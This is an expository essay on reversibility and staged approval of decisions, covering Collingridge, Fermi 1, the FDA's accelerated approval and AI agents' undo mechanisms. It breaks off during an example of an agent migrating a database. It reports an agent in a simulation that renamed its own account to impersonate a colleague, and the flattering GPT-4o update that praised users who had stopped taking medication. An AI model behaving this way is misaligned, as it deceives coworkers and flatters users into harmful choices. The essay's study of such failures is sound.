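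Finally, information is worth something only if it could change what somebody does. Graham-Tomasi makes a similar point about conservation: the prospect of better information affects how much of a resource people should use now only if some possible news would lead them to use more later and some would lead them to use less. The hospital trial fails this test if the group has already signed contracts for all twenty hospitals, or if the director who announced the plan also decides what counts as a flaw. If the group would go ahead whatever the trial revealed, the trial would be worth 10.25, and the group would do better to save the 4.75 and start everywhere at once. Conflicts of interest can also cause the opposite mistake. Pindyck cites work by MacKie-Mason on projects in which investors pay the bills while managers decide whether to continue. When the two sides learn different things about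 costs, too many projects end early.

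## What makes a step reversible

The harm a trial can do depends largely on how soon people notice a problem and how easily they can correct it. That is why Collingridge preferred corrigible decisions to better forecasts.

### Collingridge's criteria

Under Collingridge's definition, which Croy quotes, a mistake in a highly corrigible decision must be quick and cheap to correct and must also impose "only small costs" itself.

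Collingridge had three related criteria. Genus and Stirling explain controllability as the ability to steer a whole technology, not just repair one error. A technology is controllable if people can change its course in good time and at a low control cost. Flexibility means keeping alternatives available so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. A decision is insensitive to error if someone who chooses wrongly, notices and switches ends up nearly as well off as someone who chose correctly at the start.

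A café owner who rents an espresso machine by the month does well on all four counts. If the machine makes bad coffee, she notices on the first morning, can send it back, has other models to choose from, and has lost only a few days of good coffee. If she had bought the machine and had a counter built around it, she would notice just as soon but might have to live with the problem for years.

Collingridge treated corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent. Croy objects that nobody can maximise the number of open options, because every decision closes some and opens others. (Epstein's firm, for example, could use good news about prices only if it had already bought a machine.) Decision-makers need to keep the options that people will later want, which takes some ability to predict. Croy therefore recommends only that the alternatives under development always include some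 corrigible ones.

Collingridge also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. One of his cases was system-built high-rise housing, in which British builders assembled towers from concrete panels cast in factories. Ronan Point in east London had 110 flats on 22 storeys and took about two years to build. In May 1968, two months after it opened, a gas explosion blew out the panels that held up one corner, and the corner collapsed, killing four people. The council rebuilt the corner and tenants moved back. When workers took the tower down in 1986, they found that the original builders had filled many of the joints badly. Councils typically repaid housing loans over 60 years, so a tower demolished after 18 years left 42 years of repayments.

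Planners had hoped that factories would make flats quick and cheap to build. Genus and Stirling note that large, inflexible technologies can bring economies of scale if all goes well, but are slow and expensive to correct if it doesn't. To weigh the economies of scale against the difficulty of correction, a planner needs a measure of what a mistake would cost.

### Measuring the loss from a mistake

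The criteria can be combined in a simple formula:

loss from a mistaken step = harm per day × (days to detect + days to undo) + cost of undoing.

Suppose a city that wants to turn its food waste into gas can build either one large plant or ten small ones, each serving a tenth of the city. The design has a flaw that makes the plants leak foul air. If the large plant leaks, the city has to keep it running for almost two years while it builds a replacement, because no other plant can take that much waste. If a small plant leaks, the city can send that district's waste elsewhere by lorry after three weeks.

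| | One large plant | One small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Days to detect | 30 | 30 |
| Days to undo | 700 | 20 |
| Cost of undoing | £30 million | £1 million |
| Loss | £44.6 million | £1.1 million |

The large plant is ten times the size of the small one, but the loss is about forty times as great. Suppose that ten small plants, built one after another, would cost £6 million more than the large one because of lost economies of scale and the delay. The extra cost is worth paying if the chance of such a flaw is above about 14 per cent (6 ÷ 43.5), provided that the first small plant reveals it. Small units help mainly when the city builds them in sequence, because if it built all ten at once, they could all leak and there would be nowhere to send the waste.

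Croy doubts that anyone can estimate such costs early in a technology's life, when Collingridge's advice is supposed to apply. This is a serious objection to the first half of the formula, because the harm per day and the time to detection depend on what the flaw is. But the time and cost of undoing a step depend mostly on its design, and people can often estimate them in advance or even practise the reversal. The city can count its lorries without knowing what will go wrong with the plant. Collingridge advised choosing the option with the lower fixed costs when even the cost of undoing is unknown, since less money is lost if it fails.

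Evidence of an error must also reach somebody with the authority to correct it. If a complaint sits in the wrong inbox for six weeks, that adds 42 days to the formula, even if the repair takes an hour. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) asks whether evidence of errors in public-service AI systems reaches such a person, and whether a workable alternative still exists. An agency that wants to leave its cloud provider, for instance, may have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data and retrain its staff.

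### What software can and cannot undo

An AI agent's steps differ greatly in how easily people can undo them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effects of these steps as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

| Class | Example | What remains after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: people can undo it exactly | An edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Whatever happened while the edit was in place |
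| Compensatable: people can only make up for it | A payment that the recipient refunds | Fees, delay, and perhaps a missed rent payment |
| Irreversible: people can't recall it | A message someone has read, leaked data, published model weights | Nearly all of the harm |

Even an exact reversal can leave harm behind. If an agent changes the price of a coat on a website from £90 to £9, the owner can restore the old price in seconds, but may already have sold forty coats at £9.

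An action can also change class over time. A sender can easily delete an email while it waits in the outbox, but can't recall it once somebody has read it. Deleting a file is reversible as long as a backup exists. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes giving each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, based on the agent's tools and known before work starts. This would be a useful first warning, but the tools alone don't determine how reversible a task is, because an agent can use the same email tool to send a colleague a lunch invitation or to send a stranger the customer list.

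*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, which developers can always restore by cutting its working text back to an earlier point, from the state of the world. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to another colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have had the wrong name and the other colleague would still have had a puzzling message.

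### How undo works for AI agents

An early proposal, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code before it runs. But waiting for the result is safe only if people can undo the action or tolerate the worst outcome.

Patil and colleagues' system used version control to reverse changes to files. For databases, it offered two options. Holding a change open until the user confirmed it guaranteed a clean reversal but could make other users wait. Making the change at once and having a language model write a command to reverse it avoided that wait but relied on the model to get the command right. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending email, the system limited the possible damage by restricting what the agent could access. They released the software but didn't report how often its reversals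 worked.

Some later systems take snapshots, which are saved copies they can return to. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its surroundings together, because if only the files were restored, the agent would still treat the undone work as finished. The agent also keeps a record of earlier attempts, to prompt it to try something different.

Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess whether snapshots would have helped in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. By the model's assessment, restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would probably have made the same mistake again. No human checked a sample of these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with snapshots. Nearly all the runs were confined to test environments, so they show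 little about harm to outside systems.

The same runs suggest that detection is often the bigger problem. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

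Snapshots can also cause new harm. Wang and colleagues describe security research in which restored agents repeated payments they had already made, because the snapshot was taken before the payments and restoring it didn't undo the bank's records.

Staging avoids this by delaying the action. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before it releases anything. Suppose an agent reads a log file that contains a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each action looks ordinary. A check on the final message may miss the password if the agent has reworded or encoded it, but Cordon tracks where the summary came from.

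Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that led to forbidden effects when agents ran them without protection. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because Chen and colleagues developed Cordon, its perfect score needs independent confirmation. If an agent needs a reply before it can continue, staging can't hold the message back. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record to help people repair any damage.

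A system can prepare compensating actions to counteract steps that have already taken effect. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM (2025) writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. An agent that had booked a flight, then a hotel, then a car would cancel the car first. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, and a separate undo agent works back through it. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect how actions would be reversed only after those actions have happened. Compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel doesn't give refunds.

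Sah and colleagues tested a more basic problem. An agent asks a service to charge a customer, and the service does so, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent then has no evidence that the payment went through, and retrying may charge the customer twice. They ran each task once normally and once with this fault. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. Of the tasks they completed normally, they completed only 46.7 per cent with the fault. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.3 per cent of trials.

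Stronger models did not solve this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79.2 per cent of normal runs, but when they just tried again after the fault, they recovered in only 21.5 per cent of the trials that counted. The effective remedy was to have the services ignore repeated requests, which they can recognise if each request carries a label. When all the services did this, the two models recovered in 97.2 per cent of trials and caused no duplicates. Labels didn't help when the fault occurred halfway through a change. In that case, only agents that first checked what had happened recovered. They did so in 26 per cent of trials, and all of those successes came from one of the four tasks.

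These results come from 12 tasks in simulated services and measure whether an agent can finish its work safely after a fault, not whether it can reverse a bad decision. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots because an agent can't snapshot someone else's payment system, and compensating actions because the agents had none prepared. The two main ways of undoing an outside effect therefore remain untested on this benchmark.

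Where none of these methods works, people can still limit the damage. An agent with a prepaid card holding £200 can't lose more than that, however late anyone notices. This limit lowers the harm in the formula but doesn't make the step more reversible.

Research on long-running agents still rarely includes a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents' memory and governance and found some form of rollback in only 27. Even fewer dealt with effects on the outside world.

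### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o illustrates the formula in a product with about 500 million weekly users. The company released the update in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. Some posted conversations in which it applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

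According to OpenAI's 2 May account, most of the tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

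The trial with users was misleading because people often enjoy flattery. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The company had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The training and the trial therefore had the same weakness, and only the expert testers hinted at it.

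By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the first users received the new version and took about two more days to reverse it. The new instructions reduced the harm during those last two days.

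OpenAI could reverse this update quickly because it ran the model on its own computers, still had the previous version, and had given people only a few days to get used to the new one. When it withdrew GPT-4o altogether that August, after more than a year of use, users protested and OpenAI brought the model back. But five days is a long time for a product with so many users, and restoring the old model couldn't undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. Nobody knows how often the flattery led to a bad decision, but at a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 weekly users, it would have led to 5,000 of them.

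### Why nobody can recall published weights

If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version, it could have released a corrected model, but it couldn't have made anyone install it or changed the standing instructions on other people's computers. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, run them without an internet connection and train them further, and the developer can't know how many copies exist.

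In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete the ones people had already downloaded.

The number of days to undo in the formula then has no limit, and the harm stops only when people lose interest in the model or find another defence against its misuse. Finding a flaw sooner still helps, because the developer can warn users, many of whom will switch to a corrected version. But those who want the flaw, such as people using the model to write convincing scams, have good reason to keep the old version.

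## How approved steps can add up to a plan nobody would have approved

Publishing a model's weights is a single step that nobody can take back. Other plans gradually become hard to abandon. A reviewer can judge every step sensibly and still end up approving a plan they would have refused at the start, because money already spent no longer counts as a cost of continuing, or because many small risks have added up to a large one. Reviewers also fail to use their power to stop a plan, and proposers may arrange the steps so that bad news comes too late to matter.

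### When every later gate is right

Suppose a town is considering building a swimming pool. The finished pool would be worth 100 to the town's residents, and an unfinished one would be worth nothing. The work has three stages that cost 40 each, and the council votes before each stage.

| Vote before | Already spent | Still to spend | Gain from going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0 | 120 | −20 |
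| Stage 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Stage 3 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The council should refuse at the first vote, because the pool would cost 120 and be worth 100. If it pays for the first stage anyway, it should say yes at both later votes, since it can't recover what it has spent and the finished pool is worth more than the remaining work will cost. It ends up 20 worse off than if it had never started, but stopping after the first stage would leave it 40 worse off.

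People who continue a project because of what they have already spent on it commit the sunk-cost fallacy. A council that made this mistake would pay for the last stage even if its price rose from 40 to 110. The councillors in the example make no mistake after the first vote. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls persistence like theirs "rational escalation".

More votes would help only a little. If the council voted before each of twelve stages costing 10, it should refuse at the first two votes, be indifferent at the third, and continue from the fourth on. To protect itself, the council needs somebody to add up all the stages accurately at the start, and a councillor who wants the pool can easily prevent that. She can ask for 40 to dig the hole and leave the rest of the budget for another meeting, or she can estimate each stage at 30, which makes the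 pool look like a gain of 10. By the time the first bill comes in at 40, the council has reached the second row of the table.

### The reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 an American company applied to build a nuclear reactor at Lagoona Beach in Michigan, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, issued a construction permit that August, although its safety advisory committee's report was at best noncommittal. The commission later found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site, and put off its final judgement until the company had finished building the reactor and applied to operate it.

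Three trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. He thought the commission had good reason to wait, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

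The unions feared that once the company had spent a lot of money on the reactor, the commission would find it hard to refuse permission to run it. Brennan answered that the commission had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company knew "all its funds may go for naught". Another safety report and more public hearings were still to come, and the reactor would reach full power only in steps, with a hearing at each. He wrote that the judges could not assume these safeguards would fail.

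Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Hugo Black. He expected momentum to favour the applicant once millions had been spent on construction, and added, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had complained about the opposite danger, that a company might build a reactor in good faith and never get permission to run it.

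Whether the investment matters depends on the regulator's test. Suppose a reactor costs 80 to build, brings benefits worth 100 and is expected to do harm worth 50. A regulator who weighs benefits against costs would refuse it before construction, when its net value is −30, but let it run once built, when its net value is +50. A regulator who refuses any reactor with an expected harm above 10 would refuse it both times. American law set a test of the second kind, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, so in principle Brennan was right. But people have to decide what counts as adequate, and Douglas had good reason to think that a finished reactor would influence them.

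Later events did not settle the argument. The commission let the reactor, Fermi 1, start running in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside it and blocked coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. No abnormal amount of radiation escaped. Engineers had added the metal late in the project as a safety measure, so a full review before construction would probably have missed it. The accident is a better argument for raising the power slowly than for settling everything in advance. In 1972 the commission refused to extend the operating licence, which shows that it could say no, though by then the reactor had little commercial future.

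Since 1989, American applicants have been able to apply for a combined licence, which moves the main safety review ahead of construction. After that review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the present regulator, mostly checks that the plant matches what it approved. This largely meets Douglas's objection but gives up some of the learning that Brennan hoped for.

A combined licence approves a reactor's construction and operation together, but the owners must still decide whether to keep building if costs rise. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued combined licences for two reactors in Georgia and two of the same design in South Carolina, and costs at both sites rose far above the estimates. The South Carolina owners gave up in 2017, after spending about $9 billion. The Georgia owners finished in 2024, after spending more than $30 billion.

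### Small risks that pass one at a time

Approving steps separately can go wrong even when nothing has been spent on the plan and anyone can stop it for free. Suppose a safety rule forbids any step with more than a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident. A plan has ten steps, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance, so every step passes. The chance of completing all ten without a serious accident is 0.991¹⁰, or 91.4 per cent, which leaves an 8.6 per cent chance of at least one.

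This assumes that the risks are independent. If one hidden fault would cause all ten accidents, the total risk is 0.9 per cent. However the risks are connected, the total can't be more than 9 per cent. A reviewer who estimates every step perfectly but doesn't know how the risks are connected can therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of ten.

Cutting the plan into smaller pieces makes each piece look safer without making the plan safer. A hundred steps with a risk of 0.09 per cent each are far below the 1 per cent limit individually, but together they carry a risk of 8.6 per cent. The rule also allows any number of steps, so a plan could have a hundred steps at the full 1 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of ending in an accident.

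Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades, because it often requires an environmental assessment only for projects above a certain size. Ireland used to require one for peat extraction only if the site covered at least 50 hectares. Companies could strip 490 hectares of bog across ten neighbouring 49-hectare sites without anyone assessing the effect. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that such thresholds broke European law if they exempted projects that would together do significant damage. No peat project in Ireland had ever undergone an assessment, although companies were extracting peat on an industrial scale and the bogs were steadily disappearing.

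The leading American case, *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), concerned a logging road in a national forest in Idaho. The Forest Service studied the road alone, found that it would have no significant effect, and dealt with the timber sales separately. A federal appeals court stopped the road until the Forest Service assessed both together. Loggers couldn't reach the timber without the road, and the Forest Service had counted the timber as the road's main benefit. The judges also recognized the swimming-pool problem, reasoning that once the road existed, selling the timber would look attractive even if the Forest Service would have rejected the road and the sales as a package.

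American courts often ask whether a piece of a project would be worth building on its own. This test is sensible for a road that leads only to timber, but it misses independent activities that damage the same place, like the peat sites. Agencies had to consider those under a separate rule on cumulative effects. Both protections are now less certain. In 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew the regulations that contained them, and the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency approving a railway in Utah didn't have to study the extra oil drilling the railway might encourage.

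The American and European laws require somebody to consider the steps as a whole, but an agency can do that and still approve the project. The cases are good evidence that an outsider can recognise a split plan, but much weaker evidence that this leads to better decisions.

### Why people don't use the power to stop

The value of a first stage depends heavily on whether people stop after bad news. The two-stage project that illustrated Weitzman and colleagues' argument was worth 20 because the investor always stopped after bad news. If the investor carries on half the time, losing 60 each time, it is worth 5. If the investor never stops, it is worth −10.

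Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, found that venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, even though the expected returns declined. She interviewed people in the industry and analysed American investments from 1989 to 2004. Such firms should be good at stopping, because they invest in young companies in rounds, have experience, and lose money if they continue with a failure.

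The swimming pool example can't easily explain this. Continuing makes sense there because the return on new money rises at each vote, from 100 for a further 80 to 100 for a further 40. Falling returns suggest that something else kept the investors going. Guler points to politics within the firms, and to pressure from co-investors and from the people whose money the firms manage. She also suggests that safeguards against one person's bias can create these pressures. Since she didn't assign investments to firms at random, we can't tell from her figures how much each influence mattered.

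Failure is also harder to recognise than success. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler found that an investing firm's experience and its distance from the company it invested in helped explain how it handled unsuccessful investments, but not successful ones. Most investors seem able to recognise the signs of success.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) explain in *What Is Not a Real Option* that a trial can prove that a new product works, but not that it never will. If engineers miss a target, they can ask for another six months. If customers in one market don't want the product, the sales team can suggest a different market. A financial option avoids this problem because it expires on a fixed date and has an observable market value that doesn't depend on what its owner does.

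Project managers also have different interests from the executives above them. An executive with a dozen projects "holds" the options and can let one go, but the manager of a single project, whose career may depend on it, finds herself "being the option". Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

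Adner and Levinthal conclude that paying for something in instalments doesn't make it an option. If a firm values a project on the assumption that it will stop promptly, and then doesn't stop, the calculation can justify projects that lose money. They suggest fixing the target market, the technical goals and the deadline in advance. They admit that a firm that keeps to its criteria will sometimes throw away an unexpected discovery.

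McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, consider this too narrow. A firm can also shrink a project, expand it or put it to another use, and these choices are valuable too. People know more at the end of a stage than when they wrote the criteria, so they may have good reason to change them. McGrath and colleagues attribute failure to stop more to poor management than to a flaw in the theory.

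In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that better management can't remove the trade-off. The more freedom a team has to redefine its project, the harder it is for anyone to end it. For somebody approving a plan, this seems the stronger argument, because a reviewer who lets the proposer redefine success at each gate can no longer say what result would count as failure.

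Three years later, in *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects* (2007), McGrath called Guler's results "sobering" for people who, like her, had advised firms to shut down failing projects ruthlessly. She expected ordinary companies to be far worse than professional investors at shutting them down.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* examines the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, which used a series of gates to limit its early commitment to new products. In the early stages, too little was known for anyone to disprove a business case. Information was easier to get later, but by then staff were concentrating on finishing the product and had little encouragement to update the case. If they did revise it downwards, the extra attention from management seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same pattern, though two companies can't show how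 common it is.

*Rational Escalation* found in simulations that continuing a disappointing project could be worthwhile if another informative result was coming, much as in Roberts and Weitzman's model. A low cancellation rate therefore doesn't prove that people are ignoring bad news, but it is more suspicious if nobody can say what they expect to learn from the next result.

### Drugs approved before the proof

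Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a form of staged approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. Under accelerated approval, a company can start selling a drug if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

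*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) draws on FDA records to follow 46 uses of cancer drugs that the agency granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017.

| Outcome after more than five years | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

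Only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine of the 29 conversions must have gone to drugs that had shown neither. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023. In 21 of them, the FDA relied on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, which is often a surrogate measure too. One drug kept its approval despite a negative trial. The FDA therefore often converted approvals based on much the same kind of evidence it had used to grant them.

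The recorded time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period, but some slow withdrawals of the later drugs may not have happened yet. A drug approved in 2013 had about ten years in which the FDA could withdraw it, compared with about six for a drug approved in 2017. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers approvals over a longer period, 1992 to 2022, gives a median of 3.8 years for 30 withdrawals. A quarter of them took about eight years or more.

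In the first large trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, 36.3 per cent of the women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those who took a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 on condition that the company ran a second trial. That trial reported about eight years later, in 2019, and found almost no difference: 11.0 per cent of the women on the drug and 11.5 per cent of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks.

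FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company contested this and kept selling the drug until the agency withdrew it in April 2023. It took about eight years to find out that the drug's benefit didn't hold up, and another four to withdraw it. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, which pooled the randomised trials, also found no benefit.

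The approval itself had slowed research into whether the drug worked. Once doctors could prescribe Makena, few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited most of the participants abroad.

This doesn't show that the FDA should always have waited for full proof. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that, compared with waiting for the confirmatory trials, early access added about 76,000 years of life among about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68 per cent of those added years. More than half of the patients received drugs with no proven effect on survival, and 17 per cent received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew.

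*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. In the study, patients on most of the new drugs did better than patients on existing treatments. Most of its authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and patients in ordinary care who get a new drug may differ from those who don't.

The estimates by Naci and colleagues suggest that early access is worth having, and that much of its downside comes from failing to end it when a drug doesn't work. If the FDA had required prompt trials and acted quickly on the results, patients could have had the three successful drugs just as early, and fewer would have taken the unsuccessful ones.

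Congress tried to bring this about in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must report on their progress twice a year, and the agency has a shorter procedure for withdrawal. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly. It is still hard to judge whether it will do so, since the trials for many drugs approved under the new rules haven't finished.

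### When the proposer chooses the order

A company that is allowed to sell a drug before the confirmatory trial has little reason to hurry the trial. Congress and the FDA set that order, but the author of a plan can often choose the order of its steps.

Suppose a builder proposes a railway with stations, track and a tunnel. Each of the three parts costs 40, and he can build them in any order. The line will be worth 200 if the rock in the hill is sound and nothing if it isn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and only digging the tunnel will show whether the rock is sound. The builder's fee is a tenth of whatever the client spends, and the costs already include it.

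| When the builder digs the tunnel | Value to the client | Client's result | Builder's expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 + 0.5 × (200 − 80) | 20 | 8 |
| Second | −80 + 0.5 × (200 − 40) | 0 | 10 |
| Last | −120 + 0.5 × 200 | −20 | 12 |

The client wants the tunnel built first and the builder wants it built last. If it comes last, the client also falls into the trap of the swimming pool. The plan has three gates, but the client learns nothing new until after the last one. Once the stations are finished, the line has an expected value of 100 and costs only another 80 to complete, so the client should go on. The same is true after the track is finished.

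The option models in earlier sections assume that nobody's wishes affect whether the rock is sound or how likely each stage is to reveal it. Adner and Levinthal note that this kind of assumption holds for financial options, because the investor can't change either the asset's value or the market's signal about it. Valuing the railway at 20 because the client can stop between stages assumes that the tunnel comes first. If the builder chooses the order, that estimate is too high by 40.

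A proposer can also weaken the trial. For instance, the software company might be allowed to pick the trial hospital and choose the best-run one. If that cut the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the value of the trial would fall from 38.75 to 13.10, which is less than the 15 from starting everywhere. Out of 1,000 such plans, 985 would pass the trial, and 285 of those would be flawed.

Direct evidence that proposers postpone bad news on purpose is hard to find, because honest people often choose the same order. They start with the easy parts because the team knows how to do them and visible progress keeps everyone interested. There is better evidence about cost forecasts. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that 258 large transport projects cost on average 28 per cent more than forecast, and that railways cost 45 per cent more. Most projects cost more than forecast, and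 the errors hadn't shrunk in 70 years, so the researchers concluded that promoters were deliberately understating costs. This is plausible, but optimism could produce a similar pattern if promoters never learned from earlier projects.

A client who reviews the whole plan can reverse the builder's incentive. She should refuse a railway plan that puts the tunnel last, and then the builder earns nothing. If he moves the tunnel to the front, she approves the plan and he can expect to earn 8, so self-interest is enough to make him move it. This works only if she knows which stage will show whether to continue, and the builder probably knows that better than she does. She can at least ask him what result would make him abandon the railway, and when he will have it.

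### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Reviewing the whole plan at the first gate would have stopped both the swimming pool and the railway that left its tunnel until last. That is a strong reason to do it, but the review depends on honest and competent forecasts. If the railway's promoter understates the cost by a quarter, the review will approve a loss. Flyvbjerg recommends starting from the record of similar projects instead of the promoter's figures. Rail projects overrun by an average of 45 per cent, so reviewers would treat a forecast of 120 as 174 until somebody shows why this project is different.

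A running total of risk would have caught the ten-step plan at its second step. With a limit of 1 per cent for the whole plan, the first step uses up 0.9 and the second would bring the total to about 1.8. Safety officers already keep such a total for radiation. International guidelines limit workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and each worker wears a badge that records the dose. A hospital can't give a radiographer ten doses just under the limit and count each one separately. The badge measures the dose directly, but no instrument measures the chance of a serious accident, so a running total of estimated risks can be badly wrong. Somebody also has to decide which steps belong to the same plan, or the proposer can reset the total by giving the next step a new name.

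Stopping rules fixed in advance have wide support but less evidence than one might expect. In one experiment, 137 research and development managers had to decide whether to keep funding a losing project, and visual aids and advice from a consultant made them less likely to continue. This doesn't show that managers would obey a rule they had written a year earlier. Clinical researchers do follow such rules, usually with an independent committee watching the results. But a rule can stop a study too soon. Researchers ended Makena's first large trial early because the benefit looked so clear, and trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate the effect.

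McGrath and colleagues' objection also applies, because a rule may rest on assumptions that have turned out to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let people change the rule only before the results arrive, and only if someone other than the project's manager agrees.

Approvals that expire change what happens if nobody acts. The reactor company's construction permit would lapse if the company missed the completion date, unless the commission saw good cause to extend it. Makena's approval had no such limit, so the company selling the drug could keep selling it while it argued. If the approval had lapsed in 2019, that company would have had to win the argument before it could continue selling the drug.

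Europe's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, and the company must apply to renew them. In the first ten years, European regulators granted 30 and didn't revoke or suspend any. Eleven became full approvals, after about four years on average. The drugs may all have deserved renewal, but an expiry date doesn't make a regulator stop anything if renewal becomes routine.

Testing the riskiest question first raises the value of the railway from −20 to 20 without changing what gets built. The evidence from practice is mostly individual cases. X, a research laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tells its teams to start with the hardest part of a problem. Its Foghorn team wanted to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team concluded it couldn't make the fuel cheaply enough within a few years and ended the project in 2016. X chose to publicise this story,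 and there is no count of the projects that carried on.

An early test also needs enough money to be fair. *Get fat fast* describes how understaffed software projects fall behind from the start. Some people leave under the pressure, the team misses its first deadlines, and management concludes that the project can't succeed. If a client gives the builder half the cost of a proper test tunnel, the client may learn only that the builder ran out of money before reaching the rock.

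## Approving an AI agent's plan step by step

An AI agent proposes a plan and carries it out, often faster than anyone can read about it. Its user has to decide where it must stop and wait for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can deliberately choose how much freedom an agent has to act, and that this freedom need not grow with the agent's abilities. The same agent can therefore have its plan approved all at once, piecemeal or in stages.

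### One database moved in three ways

A company wants to move its database of 200,000 customer records to a new provider. Like the shopkeeper's agent in the first section, its agent plans to copy the records, check the copy, connect the website to the new database and delete the old one. This will take about sixty commands. Nobody in the office remembers that a program in the finance department still reads the old database once a quarter to send out refunds.

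Suppose the operations manager reads and approves the whole plan on Monday, then looks at the result on Tuesday. On Monday she can see that the deletion comes last and can't be undone. She can't know whether the copy will match the original, because there is no copy yet. She also doesn't know what the agent will do if a command fails overnight, because the plan describes only what happens when everything works.

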